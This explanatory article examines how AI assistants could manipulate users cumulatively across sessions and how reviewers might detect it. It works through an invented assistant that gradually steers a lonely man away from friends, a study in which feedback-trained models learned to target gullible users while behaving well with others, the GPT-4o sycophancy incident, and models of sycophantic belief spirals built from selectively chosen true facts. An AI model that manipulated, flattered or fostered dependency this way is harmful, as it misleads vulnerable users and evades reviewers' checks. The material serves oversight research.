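# Cumulative manipulation in long AI interactions: how human reviewers can detect and judge it

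## What cumulative manipulation is and what a reviewer is asked to judge

Cumulative manipulation is manipulation that appears only across a series of AI messages, sessions or personalization steps, not in any single one. It is mostly a concern with assistants and companion chatbots that people return to over weeks or months, often with a memory feature that carries details between conversations. Developers check these systems largely by having people or other language models grade individual replies, which can miss a pattern that no single reply contains.

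In an invented case, a man who lives alone talks to an assistant in twenty sessions over two months. The assistant always answers kindly, and it remembers him confiding that his sister's visits tire him and that he felt foolish at a colleague's party. Each session contains ten replies, two hundred in all. In the first five sessions, ten replies suggest that he call a friend and five invite him to come back and talk to the assistant. In the last five, four replies suggest that he call a friend and eleven invite him back. From one session to the next, the number of either kind of suggestion changes by at most one. A reviewer who opened any single reply would find it warm and within policy, and would pass it.

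Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a similar case in which a user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer may acknowledge the user's distress and offer a plausible interpretation, but across sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account and tailors its reassurance to the explanations the user accepts. They offer this as a scenario to investigate, not as evidence that assistants behave this way, and the lonely man is the same kind of example.

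### A working definition

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most proposals into three groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) draws on both sources for its experiments with chatbots.

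As a working definition, reviewers can treat manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and bypasses their reasoning instead of giving them something to assess.

"Bypasses" needs a loose reading. Taken literally, it fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it but excludes guilt trips and most of what people ordinarily call manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. In Noggle's view, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear or a choice against one's better judgement. Critics also object to "hidden", because they count nagging and peer pressure as manipulation and both are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. The dispute probably matters less for slow influence than for one-off influence, because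 the lonely man can read every suggestion the assistant makes but is unlikely to notice that their proportions have changed since the spring.

His case fits the rest of the definition fairly well. The weakness is his loneliness, along with the embarrassments he has confided. The assistant also never gives him a reason to prefer its company to his friends'. If the assistant had argued openly that he would be better off seeing fewer people, he could have disagreed. That would have been persuasion, which offers reasons a person can evaluate, though here the reasons would have been bad.

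Teachers also change beliefs over many sessions and repeat themselves on purpose. But the learner knows that this is the aim, and a good teacher gives them ways to check what was taught. Ordinary helpfulness is harder to separate from manipulation, because advice is supposed to change what people do. A useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely, as Li and colleagues stress, so a change in the user does not prove harm. Reviewers also cannot rely on asking users whether they felt helped. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites research in which users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviours for ordinary assistance.

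Context can reverse the verdict. If the man mentioned in session eight that his closest friend had moved abroad, fewer suggestions to ring that friend would be sensible. The full tests for manipulative influence have to account for such facts, and for harm and consent.

### How the influence can be spread

The shortest form of cumulative manipulation takes place over the turns of one conversation. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives a notation for this. Aₜ is the AI's message at turn t, Rₜ is the person's answer, and Hₜ is the history available before the AI produces Aₜ. The system's policy πₜ is a rule that turns Hₜ into the next message, or into a probability distribution over possible next messages. The message at turn nine therefore depends on what the person wrote at turn eight, which was partly a response to the AI's message at turn eight. Because of this dependence,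 a reviewer cannot judge a single message in isolation.

*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in dialogue, tracked when models used different tactics over four turns. Obfuscation and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) clustered early. Fabrication and faked authority came in the middle, and attempts to create dependency or use emotional blackmail came mainly in the later turns. These counts of what models wrote don't measure how much any of it influenced a person. Still, a reviewer who read only the opening turns would get a misleading picture of how those models behave.

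Influence can also spread over sessions that are days apart. The person carries the effects of one conversation into the next even if the system stores nothing, and when memory is switched on, the system carries information over too. Li and colleagues distinguish three processes that reviewers easily confuse: adapting to the text of the current conversation, retrieving stored information about the user, and changing the model's parameters through training. Most of what looks like an assistant "getting to know" someone can happen without retraining.

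The system itself may change between sessions for reasons unrelated to the user. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that ChatGPT increasingly tried to steer conversations with follow-up suggestions and that more participants went along with them. It warns that backend updates that users do not notice can cause such shifts. Studying this level requires linked records, such as the *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset, which connects more than 30,000 conversational turns to participants' psychological profiles and to measures of persuasion for each session.

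The remaining way manipulation can accumulate is through personalization steps, the successive adjustments a system makes to fit one user. Shen and colleagues distinguish adaptation that happens once, within a session, or over the long term. In the opening case, the assistant's memory might gain the note "finds visits tiring" after session three, "prefers to talk late in the evening" after session nine, and "dislikes parties" after session fourteen. Each note is accurate and would help with some request. Together they give the model a description of a man whom one would rarely advise to seek company. The transcripts contain the replies but not the notes, which the user may never see either.

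The records a reviewer needs depend on how the influence builds up. One transcript is enough to judge influence within a conversation. To judge influence across sessions, the reviewer needs all of the user's transcripts in order. For influence through personalization, the reviewer needs a log of what the system stored and when it used that information.

### Where the influence comes from

Sometimes an operator asks for the manipulation by writing a goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. Shen and colleagues did this in an experiment with 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain, who each discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. In some conditions the model had a hidden harmful incentive, such as increasing the user's dependence or serving a commercial interest; in others the hidden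 incentive was prosocial. In their example of the harmful version, the chatbot tells a lonely user that it can be the one place they come to, since it knows they are introverted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a definition of AI manipulation that fits this source: covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. An instructed goal is also the easiest source to confirm if the reviewer can get the prompt.

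A model can learn the same behaviour without such an instruction, through training on approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a therapy-like setting, the model began encouraging drug use or theft when the user wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

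The users in the experiment were simulated, their background descriptions hinted at their gullibility, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. So although the experiment is good evidence about where a manipulative habit can come from, it provides no evidence about how one builds up over twenty sessions.

A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became noticeably sycophantic. In its post *expanding on sycophancy*, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that several changes that looked beneficial individually may together have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI added that user memory made the effect worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

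The last source is an unintended bias that no instruction or reward produced. Suppose the software that condenses old conversations into memory notes keeps complaints about friends, because users write about them at length, and drops pleasant evenings, which users mention in one line. The lonely man's assistant would then be working from a record containing mostly complaints about his friends, and could turn him against company as a result.

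This source is hard to fit into a definition that requires intent, such as that of Susser and colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out several responses: drop the requirement, keep it and deny that software manipulates, speak of "manipulation-like" influence, or fault designers who took too little care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives lawyers similar options. A court could impute intent from the designer, the product or the user, or ask whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as four separate axes. That seems the most practical approach for a reviewer, who can then record a covert pattern without judging intent, and it is why the working definition above omits intent. The source still matters for the repair, which could mean deleting an instruction,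 changing a reward or fixing a memory tool.

### What a rater normally sees

In ordinary human review, a rater sees a user's prompt with either one reply or two replies side by side. The rater scores the single reply against written guidelines for accuracy, helpfulness and safety, or picks the better of the two. Developers use these judgements to test models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for producing the kind of reply that raters prefer. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how this training first succeeded on single replies and how researchers only later extended it to whole conversations.

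Longer conversations do enter the process, but usually only the last reply is rated. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that raters normally give a preference only on the final prompt, although some projects collect one at every turn and continue the conversation with the chosen answer. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the usual method, in which developers treat everything up to the user's last message as fixed context and optimize only the last reply. Raters may therefore read the earlier turns, but they are asked only whether the last reply is good given those turns, not whether the turns themselves were steering the user toward something. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) instead uses a single preference between two complete conversations, on the grounds that only a full conversation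 shows whether the objective was reached.

There are decent reasons to judge one reply at a time. Single replies are quick to read, two raters can easily compare notes on one, and a bad reply gives an engineer something definite to fix. But if raters score each reply without its history, their scores can't show a trend, because they don't depend on the order of the replies. Shuffling the lonely man's two hundred replies would erase the drift from friends to assistant but leave every score, and the average, unchanged.

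Sampling makes this worse. If a company sends a random one in a thousand replies to its raters, the chance that raters see two or more of the man's two hundred replies is under 2%, and those replies might well go to different raters. Showing raters a few more turns helps only somewhat. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, note that newer mental-health tests of chatbots tend to use a standard length of five turns, whereas the harmful spirals clinicians worry about often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

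Developers look at more than rated replies. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, lists the checks OpenAI used before the GPT-4o update: automated evaluations, spot checks and expert testing, safety evaluations, and A/B tests of engagement time and thumbs ratings on a small set of real users. According to OpenAI, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. But users' approval is a poor way to detect this fault, since the lonely man would presumably have liked his assistant too.

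Four kinds of evidence are relevant to a case like his. Message-level annotation labels one reply at a time and shows what was said. Trajectory-level review assesses a whole conversation, or all twenty of his, as a single unit and shows how the exchange developed. A longitudinal user study measures the same people repeatedly over weeks or months and shows what changed in each person, for instance whether he now rings his friends less. An aggregate outcome metric, such as the average change in contact with friends over a hundred thousand users, shows what changed across users.

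Reviewers need separate evidence for what the assistant did, how the user changed, and whether the assistant caused the change. Morrin and colleagues, most of whom are psychiatrists or other doctors, warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two users in very different states can write much the same words. If the assistant suggested ringing a friend less and less often, the reviewer would still have to ask the man whether he stopped ringing. Even if he did, lonely people sometimes withdraw further with no chatbot involved, so any measured change has to be compared with a baseline of what would have happened to the same kind of user without the influence under review.

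## How small influences add up, level off or reinforce themselves

The effect of a small weekly push over a year depends mainly on how much of each push remains when the next one arrives. If all of it remains, the pushes add up for as long as they continue. If part of each push fades, the total rises for a while and then levels off. The influence can also reinforce itself, when a person who has already shifted somewhat prompts a stronger push the next time. Two months of transcripts from the lonely man and his assistant would fit any of these patterns, but how far he had been influenced by the following spring would differ greatly between them.

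### Adding up and levelling off

One formula covers both adding up and levelling off:

x(t+1) = r · x(t) + d

Here x(t) is the person's belief shift by week t, meaning how many points their agreement with some statement has moved on a 0–100 scale, compared with what would have happened anyway. The push per week is d, and r is the retention, the share of the existing shift that survives from one week to the next. If r is 1, nothing fades and x grows by d every week. If r is below 1, the person loses (1 − r) · x between sessions. That loss grows as x grows, until it cancels the new push and the total stops at

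plateau = d / (1 − r)

With a push of 1 point a week and a retention of 0.8, the shift levels off at 5 points. Someone who has moved 5 points slips back 1 point during the week, and the next session restores it.

The best figures for r come from experiments in which a chatbot argued for a political position and researchers questioned the same people again later. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked adults in Britain to rate their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In an American experiment before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.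 *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support moved by 2 to 3 points and that roughly a third of that shift remained after a month. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, gave AFP rounder figures of around half for Britain and a third for the United States, in a report that Vanguard carried.

We can turn these into a weekly r by assuming steady exponential decay, where people lose the same share every week, and counting a month as four weeks. If half is left after a month, r is the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. If a third is left, r is about 0.76. A push of 1 point a week levels off near 6.3 points with the British figure and 4.2 with the American one. The published British range of 36% to 42% gives a plateau between 4.4 and 5.1 points, so rounding to "half" matters a little.

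These plateaus are only illustrations, because neither experiment pushed people week after week. Repetition might make later pushes more effective or make people tired of them. The topics were also public questions on which people hear many competing messages, as Vargiu and Nai point out. The lonely man probably hears few competing messages about whether his friends are worth the effort.

### Influence that fades quickly at first and then slowly

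Longer follow-ups suggest that persuasive effects do not decay at a steady rate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers contacted the people who had been the targets of persuasion again 5 to 10 months later, and half of those who answered did so at about 10 months or later. Among the 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

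If the effect had halved every month, about 3% of it would have been left after five months and 0.1% after ten. So it looks as though most of the shift disappears quickly while a small part lasts much longer. This estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the models and issues differed from those in the one-month studies. A separate experiment in the same paper, on real donations to charity, detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

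The part of an influence that fades slowly matters a lot when the influence is repeated. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 14% of every push never fades and that the rest decays so that half of the whole push is left after a month. A push of 1 point a week would then produce a shift of about 11.7 points after a year, instead of the 6.3 points it would produce if all of it faded. The fading part would level off, but the permanent part would keep adding 0.14 points a week. A reviewer who sees a user's shift flatten after two or three months therefore shouldn't assume that it has stopped growing.

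### When a feedback loop runs away

Reinforcement needs one more term. Suppose the weekly push is d + g · x, so that it gets larger as the person moves further. That could happen because the assistant agrees more readily with a confident user, or because the user starts asking more leading questions. The formula becomes

x(t+1) = (r + g) · x(t) + d

As long as r + g stays below 1, the shift still levels off, but at a higher level, d / (1 − r − g). With r at 0.84, a feedback strength g of 0.08 roughly doubles the plateau. The plateau disappears only when g reaches 0.16, because each point of existing shift then produces enough extra push to replace what fades. A weak feedback loop between a user and a chatbot therefore behaves much like ordinary levelling off, though people often talk as if any such loop must spiral.

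The table gives the shift, in points, from a push of 1 point a week under different assumptions. In the last row, r + g is 1.05, so the loop is just strong enough to make the shift grow by more each week.

| Assumption | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades (r = 1) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Half left after a month (r ≈ 0.84) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| A third left after a month (r ≈ 0.76) | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
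| Self-reinforcing (r + g = 1.05) | 4.3 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 51.1 |

After three weeks the highest and lowest rows differ by less than one point. Ordinary variation in how one person answers a survey would hide a difference that small, so a three-week study is too short to distinguish the patterns. By week 12 the differences are large. Pausing the influence also helps to distinguish the patterns. If the lonely man stopped using the assistant for a month, a shift that had been levelling off should shrink noticeably, while one that had been adding up should stay where it was.

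### A simulated spiral, step by step

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a runaway feedback loop. The researchers use "delusional spiraling" to describe cases in which long chatbot conversations leave people dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs. They cite almost 300 such cases collected by the Human Line Project. In one, an accountant named Eugene Torres started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Case reports can't establish what caused a belief, so the researchers tested whether sycophancy could produce a spiral in a simulated user who reasons perfectly.

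The user is unsure about one yes-or-no question. In the running example, the question is whether vaccines are safe, and the true answer is yes. She starts out believing each answer is 50% likely. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. The simulation draws it at random according to her current belief, so if she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
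2. The bot privately draws two facts, which one can think of as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the false claim.
3. The bot picks one thing to tell her. An impartial bot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic bot gives whichever answer most supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents one if neither fact will do.
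4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the bot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the bot answers sycophantically in a given round. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate it at 50% to 70% for leading models, based on other researchers' tests. The bot has no view on vaccines and no plan to convince the user of anything. If she says in the next round that vaccines are probably safe, it will support that instead.

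Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate (π) from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. A spiral counted as "catastrophic" if the user reached at least 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 rounds. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, though an unlucky run of facts occasionally produced one. They were significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they occurred in half of the conversations. At π = 1, the bot's answers carried no information about vaccines, and users became convinced of whichever side they had first leaned towards.

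A second bot made things up at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the first bot did at every rate of fabrication. Bad information therefore caused only part of the problem, and tailoring it to the user's last message caused the rest.

### How true statements can mislead

Chandra and colleagues found that stopping the bot from inventing facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. The bot they tested could report only true facts but could choose which ones. Spirals still increased with the sycophancy rate, and the increase was already significant at a rate of 0.1.

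A fact that points towards the false claim has a probability of 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it isn't, so hearing it multiplies the user's odds on the claim by 1.5. A fact pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. The user starts at even odds. Her belief in the false claim rises to 60% after one net fact in its favour, 77% after three and 92% after six. Twelve net facts are enough to reach 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, because 1.5 to the power 12 is about 130.

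An impartial bot reports a fact that favours the false claim in 40% of rounds. A fully sycophantic bot that chooses between two facts can report a favourable one whenever at least one of the two is favourable, which happens in 64% of rounds (1 − (3/5)²). If the user says in every round that vaccines are dangerous, she hears an average of 0.28 more facts for that claim than against it per round (0.64 − 0.36), and she is 99% sure of it after about 43 rounds. With an impartial bot, she would move towards the truth by an average of 0.2 facts per round.

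The 64% applies only to rounds in which she voices the false claim. When she voices the true one, the bot reports a fact against it only if it has no other kind to report, which happens 16% of the time. At the start, when she is equally likely to voice either claim, the average is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. The bot's selection of facts begins to work against her once chance has made her more than about 71% confident in the false claim. Above that level, the average round makes her more confident in it. Hearing three more facts for the false claim than against it is enough to take her past this tipping point. If the bot is sycophantic in fewer than about 42% of rounds, there is no tipping point, and spirals come from bad luck that the bot is too slow to correct.

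Suppose the day's headlines are a large study finding no link between vaccines and autism and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. A user says she is worried about the flu shot, and the bot mentions the allergic reaction but not the study. A fact-checker would pass that message and the forty that follow. AIhub, reporting on the American and British persuasion experiments, quotes a similar warning that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A reviewer has to compare what the bot said with what it could have said, which calls for a review of the whole conversation.

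### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. On average she succeeds, and with a very sycophantic bot she learns to discount what it tells her and stays near 50%. Catastrophic spirals are much rarer than for the unsuspecting user, but they are still significantly more common than with an impartial bot at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. From 0.6 upwards they become less common because such blatant flattery is easy to notice, so a moderately sycophantic bot is more dangerous to this user than an extremely sycophantic one.

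When a warning has put the user on her guard, a bot restricted to true facts causes more spirals than one that invents things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect statistically than fabrication. If they are right, making a model more accurate without making it less sycophantic would remove some of the evidence that users and reviewers rely on. The increases above the baseline are sometimes small, but among a billion users, even one extra spiral per thousand would affect a million people.

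### What the model leaves out

The user in these simulations is an ideal reasoner, and Chandra and colleagues argue that if such a user can be misled, ordinary people can be too. That seems right, but the simulated user also has no source of information other than the chatbot. Real people reason less well but usually have other sources, such as newspapers, doctors and relatives who disagree with them, so they could be either more or less vulnerable than the simulated user.

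Later models fill part of this gap. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) also finds a critical threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens what the user was already inclined to believe, but in its model, strong enough outside evidence can reverse the belief. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticizes earlier models for leaving out other influences and examines whether a few well-connected, well-informed people could stop false beliefs from spreading through a network. It also describes a model by Gallacher in which the bot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. These are all mathematical models of hypothetical users, but they suggest that isolation is worth recording in a review and that it puts the lonely man at greater risk.

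The simulated user also forgets nothing, so her retention is 1. Suppose instead that her accumulated evidence faded at the rates measured for political persuasion, and that she voiced the false claim once a day to the truthful but fully sycophantic bot. She would gain about two net facts a week. Her total would level off at around twelve with the British figure, right at the 99% confidence line, or at around eight with the American one, which corresponds to about 96% confidence. This calculation is rough because nobody knows whether evidence from a chatbot fades like that, but it suggests that forgetting might slow a spiral without preventing it.

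In the model, the question has only two answers, and Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers instead of estimating them from conversations. They report that the general pattern doesn't depend much on those choices. The model also covers only belief, and leaves out the long hours of use and withdrawal from other people that often accompany real cases.

### What experiments with people show

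In a loop of this kind, the chatbot agrees with the user, the agreement makes the user more certain, and the user's greater certainty brings more agreement. Researchers have tested some of these steps in people, though mostly one at a time.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a complete loop, with 1,401 participants in all. In the first, 50 people judged whether groups of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as more sad. New participants then worked alongside the classifier for 300 trials, always giving their own answer before seeing the classifier's. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7%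 in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

When participants saw other people's answers instead, and knew it, their bias did not grow. The difference came partly from the answers and partly from who participants thought had given them. Participants who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person ended at 55.3%, and those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI ended at 54.6%. People also became more biased in another task, where they estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right while a deliberately biased algorithm overestimated the number. In a follow-up with 50 new participants, the bias grew steadily over five blocks. Participants believed that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same size. The accurate algorithm improved their judgement, so learning from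 an algorithm is not harmful in itself.

This is good evidence that repeated exposure to a biased AI can gradually shift people's judgements without their fully realizing it. It is weaker evidence for a spiral in one user, because the loop ran from one group of people through the classifier to a different group, and the classifier did not adapt to the people it influenced. The classifier's own rate was 65%, so participants who were only learning to match it would presumably have levelled off around there. The replication with the dots came from the same researchers, and neither task involved conversation. An independent repeat with a chatbot that adapts to each user would be more informative.

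Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, come closer to how people use chatbots. They begin with a calculation. Suppose a user holds several hypotheses with different probabilities and voices one of them, h\*, drawn according to those probabilities. The bot replies with an example that fits h\*. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might have voiced, such examples turn up exactly as often as the user already expected, so on average they change nothing:

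E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here d₀ is what the user knew beforehand and d₁ is the bot's example. Each user still grows more certain of some hypothesis, but the changes cancel out across many users, so a company that tracked only their average belief would see no change. The result resembles Chandra and colleagues' simulation at π = 1, where half of the users became sure of the truth and half became sure of the opposite.

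Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 people on a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, rated their confidence, and received further sequences from GPT-5.1 over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of the participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with the model in its default state. Confidence in the default group rose about as much as it did among people whose bot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Fewer people found the rule with bots that confirmed their guesses than with bots that contradicted them (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference could have been chance. The results show that confirming examples can raise confidence without improving accuracy, but the task took only about five minutes, so they provide little evidence about what happens over weeks.

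There is also evidence that people return to sycophantic AI. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and increased their trust in the AI, preference for it and dependence on it. This would help keep a reinforcing loop going, since people would soon stop using an assistant whose flattery irritated them, and it could no longer influence them.

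Other results point towards levelling off. In the control condition of *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants' acceptance of a persuasive message rose after the first of five turns, but it did not differ significantly between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. Acceptance would be expected to rise faster in later turns if the influence reinforced itself, but five turns are few, and a non-significant difference may still be real. The fading seen in the political experiments also works against self-reinforcement, at least when people go weeks without another conversation.

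Evidence is missing for the last link, which is whether a user who has become more certain then receives more one-sided replies, and whether those replies move the same user further. Testing this would require measuring both the user's belief and the assistant's behaviour at every session. The *Talk2AI* dataset partly meets this requirement, because its 770 participants discussed the same topic with the same model in four weekly sessions and reported after each one how far it had changed their views. But those reports give the size of a change without its direction, and there is no comparison group because every participant talked to an AI. The models also had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's arguments, which makes them unlike the agreeable assistants that cause the most concern. An eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion tests more directly whether repeated influence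 accumulates.

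## What rating single messages can and cannot show

Few reviewers can run an eight-week experiment before a model is released, so most reviews start with rating individual messages. This method catches some kinds of manipulation very well and others hardly at all. How well it works depends heavily on choices the reviewer makes before anyone reads a message.

### Setting up the ratings

The reviewer first writes a codebook that defines each label and gives examples of replies that do and don't fit it. For the lonely man's assistant, one label might be "discourages other company". It would cover a reply that describes seeing friends as tiring or risky, but not one that offers sympathy after a bad evening. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) uses seven tactics from Noggle's work, such as guilt-tripping and peer pressure, because members of the public already understand those terms.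 *CogManip* uses 15 strategies and scores each from 0 to 10. A longer list gives more detail but also more for raters to disagree about.

Raters also tend to find only the cues on their list. For the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) chose eight cues after consulting academics in several fields. The cues include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency, but none of the eight covers a warm invitation to come back tomorrow.

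The next choice is how much context to show raters. A rater who sees only the reply works quickly, but can't tell whether "you could stay in and talk to me" responds to the user's plan to visit his sister or to his complaint that the buses have stopped running. Raters can also read a few earlier messages (three in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026)), but each label then takes longer and costs more. The judges in *CogManip* also read the private reasoning that the model wrote before each reply. That reasoning can reveal a plan to manipulate, but a rater who has read it may see manipulation in a reply that would otherwise look harmless.

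Raters then need training. Contro and colleagues accepted only people who scored 100% on a test that asked them to match tactics to definitions, answer a difficult comprehension question and label a sample conversation. Such a test keeps out careless raters, but it also excludes people who understand manipulation differently, so agreement among those who pass probably overstates how much the public would agree.

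To measure agreement, at least two people have to label the same messages without seeing each other's answers. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second independently relabelled 100 of them. Relabelling a subset takes much less work than labelling everything twice, and it provides an estimate of how many labels would change if someone else had done the work.

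Reviewers must decide how many raters have to agree before a reply is flagged. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) had five students label each dialogue and used the majority label. Suppose each of five raters has a 40% chance of noticing a faint cue and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply, and that they err independently. If three must agree, they catch the cue 32% of the time and flag about 0.1% of harmless replies. If one flag is enough, they catch it 92% of the time but flag 23% of harmless replies. Majority voting therefore suits overt manipulation but discards most of the faint signals that a reviewer of cumulative manipulation is looking for.

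### How far raters agree

The table shows published agreement among human raters, measured by kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the sources have not been described yet. For *MentalManip* (2024), 17 students labeled dialogues from films. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye.

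| Source | What the raters labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *MentalManip* | Manipulation in film dialogues | 0.60 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Manipulation in reality-television dialogues | 0.43 |
| Contro and colleagues | Manipulation in simulated chatbot conversations | 0.61 |
| Contro and colleagues | Individual tactics in those conversations | 0.17 to 0.59 |
| Shen and colleagues | Tactic used in one chatbot turn | 0.47 |
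| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | 0.91 to 1.00 |

Most of these labels apply to a whole dialogue. Shen and colleagues report the closest figure for subtle influence in single chatbot messages, an agreement score of 0.47. Their two trained annotators chose the same tactic for 55% of 98 turns. The same annotators reached 0.80 when they judged how strongly the model pursued a hidden incentive over a full conversation. The comparison rests on only 17 conversations, and the two judgments used different scales, but it suggests that people may agree more easily on a conversation's overall direction than on the tactic used in each message.

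Agreement figures are easy to misread when the label is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 5 replies out of 100 and have only 2 of those in common. They agree on 94 replies, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5% anyway, so

kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.93 for the same labels. Contro and colleagues report both alpha and AC1, which are 0.24 and 0.76 for emotional blackmail. The raw counts are perhaps most informative for a reviewer. The two raters flagged 8 different replies in total, and both flagged 2 of them.

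An LLM judge, a language model that applies the codebook, makes labelling cheaper but does not clarify what a vague label means. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 coding studies with language models. In the seven studies where human coders agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and those same models agreed with the human coders at 0.29 to 0.44.

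Akbulut and colleagues found something similar with manipulative cues. Their judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 and their agreement with laypeople was −0.05, which is no better than chance. The researchers think the judge may have learned a more stable and conservative reading of the cues than laypeople have. But 0.15 is also very low, so it seems safer to conclude that nobody can yet label the borderline cases reliably.

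### Whether the tactics predict a change in belief

Even perfect agreement among raters would show only that a reply contains a tactic. Two large experiments measured both the tactics and what happened to the people exposed to them.

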